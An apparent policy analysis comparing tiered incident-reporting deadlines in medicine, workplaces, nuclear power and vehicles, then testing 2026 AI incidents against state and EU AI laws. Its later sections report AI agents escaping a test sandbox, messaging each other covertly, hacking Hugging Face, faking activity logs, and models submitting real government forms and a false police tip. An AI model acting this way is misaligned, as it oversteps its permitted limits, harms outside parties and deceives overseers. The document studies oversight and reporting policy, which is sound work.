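| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
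| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

All three kinds of event have the same default deadline, yet manufacturers were about half as likely to report a death late as a malfunction. They may take deaths more seriously, or expect more trouble for reporting them late. Either way, manufacturers already treat severe events as more urgent without a separate deadline for them. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device, compared with 6.9% for the lowest.

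Two-thirds of the late reports were more than 180 days old. Few of these can have been late because a company needed another week to investigate. MedTech Dive reports one explanation from BD, which makes infusion pumps and was one of the companies with the most late reports. After an inspection in March 2020, BD reviewed two million old service records and reported the events it found. If that is right, BD didn't know for months or years that it had anything to report, and a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

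Three manufacturers, about one in a thousand, and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, or about 329,000, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The researchers took the overall results as a sign that reporting on time is feasible, and recommended warning letters, follow-up enforcement and possibly a public list of companies with many late reports. With late reports this concentrated, the FDA could fix much of the problem by dealing with a handful of companies.

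The study can't show how well the five-day tier works, because the FDA's database doesn't mark which reports belong in it. A report that arrives on day 20 counts as on time even if the manufacturer should have filed it by day five. A future study of California's SB 53 could have the same problem, because the state's form isn't required to mention imminence. The study also relies on dates supplied by the manufacturers, and it can't count events that nobody reported.

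### Workplaces

American employers have eight hours to report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or its state equivalent. They have 24 hours to report an injury that leads to a worker's hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. These deadlines are currently set in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*.

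These tiers need almost no judgement about severity or danger. The employer still has to decide whether the injury was work-related, but that is usually obvious for an injury such as a hand crushed in a press. OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses* adds fixed cut-offs. A death is reportable only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and a hospital admission only if it occurs within 24 hours. The cut-offs will miss some serious cases, such as a wound that becomes infected and puts the worker in hospital three days later, but they leave little room for dispute.

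It is also simple to set a new deadline when an incident becomes more serious, because both deadlines run from when the employer learns of the reportable event. If a worker enters hospital on Monday and dies the following week, the employer has eight hours to report the death after learning of it, whatever it reported on Monday. The EU's AI Act could adopt the same rule to avoid its uncertainty about injured people who later die.

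OSHA introduced the present system in January 2015. Before that, employers had to report hospital admissions only if a single incident put at least three workers in hospital, and they had eight hours to do so. The change required employers to report more incidents but gave them more time, much as Arnold and Llerena propose for AI. OSHA gained a lot of new information as a result. Employers reported 23,282 severe injuries in the first 28 months, and 9,034 in 2024, or about 25 a day, according to OSHA's *2024 Severe Injury Report Statistics*.

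Employers still fail to report most injuries that put workers in hospital, as Michigan's records show. Every hospital in the state reports work-related injuries to a separate monitoring system, so researchers can see which ones employers did not report. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the two sets of records by name, employer, date and injury. It identified 2,887 workers hospitalized with work injuries between 2016 and 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%. The share rose from 42% to 45% over the three years, but the increase was not statistically significant.

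The researchers then did the same for amputations, and the result was no better. *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, by Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, found that employers had reported 575 of 1,366 cases, or 42.1%. The researchers also used the overlap between the two sources to estimate that both had missed another 465 amputations. Including those, employers reported only about 31%. An earlier analysis in Massachusetts found almost the same rate, 38 out of 120, or about 32%.

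Employers almost always know when a worker has lost a finger and that the injury counts, so difficulty with classification can't explain most of the missing reports. In Michigan, employers with at least 250 workers reported 67.9% of amputations, while those with ten or fewer reported 18.2%. OSHA's former head, David Michaels, estimated that employers nationwide failed to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries. He thought that many small and medium-sized employers didn't know about the rule, and that others saw little downside to ignoring it.

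The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) examined 21 deaths and injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the incident. OSHA should have penalised the employer in 17 of those cases but didn't. The average initial penalty it did impose for late reporting was about $2,800. OSHA had no formal guidance on detecting unreported injuries, and some of its officials said they could rely only on what employers told them.

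The audit found no comparable estimates for deaths, so it is unclear whether the eight-hour tier works better than the 24-hour one. Even if it does, the shorter deadline may not be the reason, because some OSHA offices check with medical examiners to find deaths that employers haven't reported.

Early reports don't always lead to early action. Michigan inspectors typically arrived within a month of an employer's report, but in the study of hospital admissions, 246 of the 465 employers they inspected had still not corrected the hazard. Nationally, OSHA often asked employers to investigate the injury themselves. In an estimated 87% of those cases, the agency either couldn't justify that decision or closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had removed the hazard.

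The short deadlines make sense because, as the Inspector General explains, they let inspectors see the site undisturbed and interview witnesses while they still remember what happened. But if the inspector comes three weeks later, a report on day five would have been nearly as useful. In that case, reporting within 24 hours helps only if someone preserves the evidence or warns other workers before the inspector arrives.

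### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to report events within one, four or eight hours, and the one-hour deadline applies to declared emergencies. Its main advantage is that operators don't have to work out during a crisis what counts as an emergency.

Nuclear plants use four emergency classes, ranging from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". Each plant has a list of the conditions that put it in each class, so an operator can read the instruments and look up the class. Losing all outside electricity for 15 minutes is typically an unusual event. If the backup generators fail as well, the plant is typically in a "site area emergency", the second-highest class.

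These conditions mostly describe the state of the plant rather than the harm it has done, so a plant can declare a general emergency before anyone has received a dangerous dose of radiation. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, imminent danger usually matters only after someone has been injured. A developer could write a similar list of conditions for its own systems. It might include an unknown process that has had access to the model's weights for 15 minutes, or an agent that has opened a connection from a test environment to the internet. An automated monitor could check both conditions without anyone deciding what "imminent" means.

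A 2011 rule also required plants to be able to recognise, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that the plant had crossed a threshold. The one-hour deadline for notifying the NRC runs from the declaration, so without this rule a slow decision would have postponed the deadline. A slow decision can postpone the deadline in New York's AI law in the same way, if the law is read leniently.

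The NRC's rules also handle worsening incidents better than the American AI laws, which make updates optional. Plant operators must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition and any change from one emergency class to another.

Nuclear plants can withdraw a notification if later analysis shows that the event wasn't reportable. For example, an operator might notify the NRC within eight hours that a safety pump would have failed in an accident, then withdraw the notification weeks later when engineers calculate that the pump would have worked. The number of withdrawals isn't enough to judge the system, because a high number could mean that the criteria are unclear or that operators sensibly report first and do the calculations afterwards.

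It is also hard to tell how much the tiered deadlines themselves contribute to reporting by nuclear plants, because NRC inspectors work full-time at each site and an operator who concealed an emergency would have to hide it from them. There are also few plants, and their operators are trained, licensed and used to constant supervision. Frontier AI developers are also few, but no government inspector works in their offices.

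### Automated vehicles and Chinese cybersecurity

Wei and Heim point out that the United States already requires incident reporting for one kind of AI, autonomous vehicles. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies that make or operate cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report crashes. They had one day to report the most serious crashes, including any that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, and had to send an update after ten days. For cars with automated driving, they also had to list less serious crashes in a monthly report.

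In June 2025, an amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days. NHTSA said the changes would focus reporting on critical safety information and remove unnecessary or duplicative requirements. The changes were part of a broader policy to reduce regulatory barriers to automated vehicles.

The longer deadline is defensible if NHTSA seldom acts on the first day, and companies can use the extra time to retrieve the car's data. But if a software fault caused the crash, thousands of other cars may have the same fault, and the agency now hears about it up to four days later. The amendment also narrowed which driver-assistance crashes companies must report, so comparing the number of reports before and after June 2025 would not isolate the effect of the deadline.

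The order's test for whether a system was involved in a crash is more useful to AI legislators than its deadlines. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so nobody has to decide whether the system caused the crash. This brings in some crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, but a company can usually find out from the car's records in minutes whether the system was in use.

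A prompt report can still mislead. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades, partly by numerical thresholds. For example, a leak of the personal data of more than a million people is a "relatively major" incident, and a leak affecting more than 100 million is "particularly major". Organisations must report incidents in the top three grades.

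An organisation's deadline for reporting an incident depends on what it operates, not on the incident's severity. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour, central government bodies two, and most others four. The incident's severity grade affects how quickly officials must pass the report on. If a major incident hits critical infrastructure, the supervising department has half an hour to tell the national authorities.

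This division of labour is sensible because an operator knows from the start whether it runs critical infrastructure, but may need days to count the stolen records. The operator still has to judge whether the incident reaches the lowest reportable grade, which won't always be obvious within an hour. The deadlines for officials are also worth copying, because a warning does little good if it reaches the wrong office within an hour and stays there for a week. California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward reports but sets no deadline for doing so.

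### What carries over to AI

Observable criteria seem easier to apply than judgements about cause. In the drug audit, 122 of the 160 reports failed at least one of the three criteria. In Michigan, employers sent in 1,260 valid reports of hospital admissions and 257 invalid ones, some of which made simple mistakes such as counting an emergency department visit as an admission. The comparison is rough because cancer patients have many serious medical events with or without a new drug, and drug companies have lawyers who would rather report too much than too little.

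| | Drug trials | US medical devices | Michigan workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judgement | Is there evidence that the drug caused the reaction? | Did the device contribute, and is action needed? | Was the worker admitted to hospital, or did they lose an eye or part of their body? |
| Reports that didn't meet the criteria | 76% | No figure | 17% of reported hospital admissions |
| Reportable events that companies never reported | No figure | No figure | 56% of hospital admissions; 58% of amputations |
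| Reports known to be late | No figure | 16% of those with usable dates | No figure |

Companies can still fail to report when the criteria are clear, as happened with amputations. Clear criteria make it easier to prove afterwards that a company should have reported, but this helps only if someone checks whether companies reported.

None of these figures isolates the effect of tiers, because none of the studies compares similar incidents under different deadlines while holding everything else constant. OSHA's 2015 reform changed the deadline, the events it covered and the amount of publicity at once. Manufacturers already report deaths faster than malfunctions under a uniform rule, so if they did the same under a tiered rule, the tiers might not be the cause.

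Differences within a tier suggest that other factors affect reporting more than the length of the deadline does. Large and small employers in Michigan had the same 24 hours to report the same injuries, yet the large ones reported a share nearly four times as high. This may be partly because large employers are more likely to know the rule, have safety staff and expect an inspection. A legislator who wants more reports should probably spend money on publicity and inspections before shortening a deadline from 72 hours to 24.

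Stronger enforcement also has drawbacks. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely promote both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know. They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System the best model of a voluntary scheme. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, and can promise anonymity to those who report. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate by Dolbeer (2015) that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. These reports come from at least ten sources, and people are unlikely to blame pilots for such collisions, whereas AI developers will often have more to lose from a report.

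The frontier developers covered by the state laws resemble Michigan's large employers more than its small ones, which is mildly encouraging, but even the large employers failed to report about a third of amputations. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will also cover many small companies, some of which may never have heard of it.

AI incidents are also more like drug reactions than amputations, because their cause is often unclear. If a user kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, investigators have to ask whether he would have done so anyway. A drug company can compare its patients with a control group, but a chatbot company usually has no comparable group of non-users. Reports that depend on causation could therefore be even less informative than the FDA's. A test based on involvement, like the 30-second rule in the vehicle order, would work for a model that controls a machine.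 It would be much too broad for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom die every week for unrelated reasons.

The studies in Michigan were possible only because hospitals record amputations whether or not the employer reports them. AI incidents have no equivalent independent record. Wei and Heim note that the existing public databases of AI incidents lack support from industry and government, and often lack the detail needed to learn from a case. The theft of a model creates no hospital record, and the developer may have the only logs. If frontier developers reported only 42% of their critical safety incidents, nobody outside the companies could currently work that out.

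## Two cases from 2026 tested against the deadlines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI itself. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including one run by the State Department. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

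A reporting law can fail in three ways. In a threshold failure, the law doesn't cover the incident, so no deadline applies. In a tier failure, the law covers the incident but allows too much time to report it. In a detection failure, the company doesn't know about the incident, so the deadline hasn't started to run. Changing the deadlines can fix only a tier failure. The two cases contain threshold and detection failures, but no clear tier failure.

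### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through security flaws they found, then attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

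| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails, and later rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials, break in and spread through its systems |
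| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company had already contained and reported to law enforcement, though it still didn't know which model the agents ran on.

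The date on which OpenAI notified the EU isn't public, but European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before these became public (Foo, 2026). OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so if the officials were right, it must have contacted the Commission on one of those two days. That first contact may have been only a briefing, with the formal report following later.

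### California: "did not meet the threshold"

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

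Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't fit, because they require deaths, injuries or enormous damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but they injured nobody. That leaves deception. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena went through its elements and found doubt about each one:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
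- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This element is arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment, and apparently didn't expect an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and most improvements in AI capabilities also increase the damage that agents could do.

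The evidence on the first element is now stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow's statement.

The third element is still weak, although OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and stealing the answers to a test falls far short of that. The definition does include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, which describes this incident well, but such an attack must also pose a risk that large, so Snow was probably right about the law.

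The process was still unsatisfactory. The evidence about the logs came from an investigation that OpenAI allowed but could have refused. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation either.

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report to California would have been due on 4 August, fifteen days after it discovered its agents' role. The 24-hour deadline wouldn't have applied, since nothing suggested that anyone was about to die or suffer a serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. They use the same definition, so it would have been just as unclear whether the breach qualified under them, and their 72-hour deadlines would have expired on 23 July. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his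 vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, and its 72-hour deadline would have expired the same day. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made it do so sooner.

A lower threshold could have made a much bigger difference. Suppose SB 53 had required developers to report any escape from a training or test environment, and the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' activity in late May had recognised it as an escape by 31 May. Even with fifteen days to report, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 15 June, 25 days before the agents found Hugging Face's credentials. A 24-hour deadline would have made the report due on 1 June. Either deadline would have left time to ask whether the sandbox was secure before the July tests.

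That assumes the team's observations would have reached whoever files the reports. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July didn't know about the message board or its significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

### The European Union: a five-day deadline, if the Act applies

Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't cover the breach, because an internal hacking test isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. Any duty OpenAI had to report the breach came from Article 55, and the deadline came from the code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Both the circumstances of the test and the harm it caused leave room for doubt about whether OpenAI had that duty.

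Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes a dispute over what this means when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. On a literal reading, the exemption still holds. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, done to gather data, and OpenAI never intended to test its agents on Hugging Face. However, laboratory tests are presumably exempt because they don't affect outsiders, and this test affected Hugging Face.

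Digital SME, a European association of small technology companies, makes an argument that avoids that dispute. It argues that OpenAI had reporting duties for the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was a released product available in Europe. GPT-5.6 Sol played a fairly small part in the attack. Agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

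In their October article for Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason to expect this is that the breach involved both released and unreleased models. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger claim to the exemption. Developers often test their most capable models for months before releasing them, so the next escape may well involve only an unreleased model.

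Even if the Act applies, the breach may not be serious enough. The definition quoted by DLA Piper covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of the listed harms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so the disruption wasn't irreversible. The harms most likely to qualify are serious harm to property and, if the agents took personal data, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. The code's tier for serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the code can't extend what the Act requires.

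| Rule | Was the breach reportable? | Tier | Due date, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies | Serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 25 July |
| California | Probably not | Default: 15 days | 4 August, if reportable |
| New York and Illinois, if in force | Probably not | Default: 72 hours | 23 July, if reportable |

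If OpenAI had treated the breach only as harm to property or a violation of rights, it would have had fifteen days to report under the code, until 4 August. It apparently informed the Commission by 21 July, so the choice of tier had no practical effect. The AI Office couldn't have fined OpenAI for a late report in July, because its enforcement powers, listed in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), began on 2 August.

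A fast report might still have helped others. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the incident. Authorities told of the attack on 21 July could have warned similar services two weeks earlier than authorities told on 4 August. This is a reason to doubt Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that such a breach could have a relaxed deadline. The benefit would have been modest, because OpenAI was contacting the owners of the affected services itself.

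### OpenAI's earlier incidents

OpenAI's agents were also active on other organisations' websites in May. They took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Independent researchers say the agents also targeted RubyGems, a software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company hadn't filed a formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, which suggests that it may be reading the EU's definition of a serious incident narrowly.

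News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv says that it didn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that it did, citing a Commission spokesperson. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the spokesperson says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have been the one about Hugging Face.

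Hennis accepts that OpenAI reported the wiki takeover, but doubts that it had to, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and property damage was slight. The code, unlike the laws themselves, states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is one reason to report a doubtful case.

Hennis also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they commented publicly. If they waited as long to tell the Commission, and if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, they missed the code's five-day deadline. The Commission won't say when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't check. A shorter deadline wouldn't solve that problem, because a company that ignores a five-day deadline can also ignore a two-day one.

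The Commission itself seems to lack a full list of incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Reliable reporting of every such incident would have given it the number.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false tip

In Anthropic's best-known incident, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, as Hoefer describes. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

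In July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic (October 2026) called the impact of its models' actions minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

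None of the laws set a deadline for either incident. Filling in a public form isn't a serious cybersecurity breach, and neither incident led to any of the harms in the EU's definition. The incidents don't meet the state laws' criteria either. A model that replaces a broken practice form with the real one isn't obviously deceiving its developer, and 20 unprocessed visa applications don't show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws wouldn't have set a deadline even if they had been in force. At most, the incidents were near misses under the EU code, which can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, as Hennis points out.

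Whether the laws should cover incidents this minor is debatable. A duty to report every misdirected web form would produce many unneeded reports. But the visa applications were a repeated fault, and the State Department would surely have wanted to know about the first few in May, before the model filed more in August. Anthropic presumably hadn't noticed the May applications by August, since it hadn't repaired the test.

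Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is a stronger argument for a lower threshold. Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents, according to Mission Local. They resemble the Hugging Face breach and raise the same questions about the EU's five-day tier and testing exemption.

### What different deadlines could have changed

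An authority hears about an incident only after the company detects it and then uses some or all of its reporting time. Suppose a law had covered the Philadelphia tip and Anthropic had taken 60 days to notice it. The table compares the latest the police would have heard in that case with the latest they would have heard from a company that noticed within a week.

| Deadline after awareness | Latest report if detection takes 60 days | Latest report if detection takes 7 days |
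|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Day 61 | Day 8 |
| 72 hours | Day 63 | Day 10 |
| 5 days | Day 65 | Day 12 |
| 15 days | Day 75 | Day 22 |

Replacing the longest deadline (15 days) with the shortest (24 hours) saves 14 days. Detecting the tip within a week saves 53 days under any of the deadlines. A company that detects the tip quickly and has 15 days to report it would therefore inform the police well before one that detects it slowly and has 24 hours.

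The 60 days are an assumption, because the two months the police complained about include the time Anthropic took to report. If Anthropic had found the tip after a week and then spent seven weeks deciding what to do, a 24-hour deadline would have removed nearly all of that delay.

Slow detection would have mattered far more if the police had believed the tip. Officers might have raided a house because of it on 20 July and seriously injured someone, with Anthropic discovering the submission on 20 September. If California had treated this as an injury caused by loss of control, the report would have been due on 5 October, 77 days after the raid. The 24-hour tier wouldn't have applied, because the danger would have ended two months before the discovery.

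OpenAI's detection was faster but still too slow to help Hugging Face. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later. By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face has also had to improve its monitoring, after the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. A serious signal should now reach its staff within minutes on any day.

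Developers hope to catch misbehaviour in AI agents by reading the reasoning that the models write down as they work. Küsters argues that being able to spot a problem in one agent's reasoning does not mean being able to raise a timely alarm across millions of runs.

A law could press companies to detect incidents sooner by counting the deadline from the incident itself. For the Philadelphia tip, a fifteen-day limit would have expired in July or August, perhaps weeks before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. Such a limit would in effect penalize slow detection, which would be unfair if even a careful company would have missed the incident. A milder version would require a company that discovers an incident more than 30 days late to explain why. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois also helps when someone in the company has seen the warning signs, as at OpenAI in May, but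 not when nobody has looked.

Monitoring duties address the problem more directly. The EU code already requires its signatories to look for incidents, and Hennis notes that it lists watching public forums for patterns of use as one method. Such monitoring could have revealed the takeover of the German wiki.

A shorter deadline would have been useful if OpenAI had noticed the attack earlier. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents were breaking into more of the company's own research systems. If OpenAI had discovered their role in the Hugging Face breach on 13 July but struggled to shut them down, the code would have allowed it to wait until 18 July to tell the AI Office, while the agents were still active and able to attack other companies. A 24-hour deadline for continuing intrusions would have required that warning by 14 July, four days sooner.
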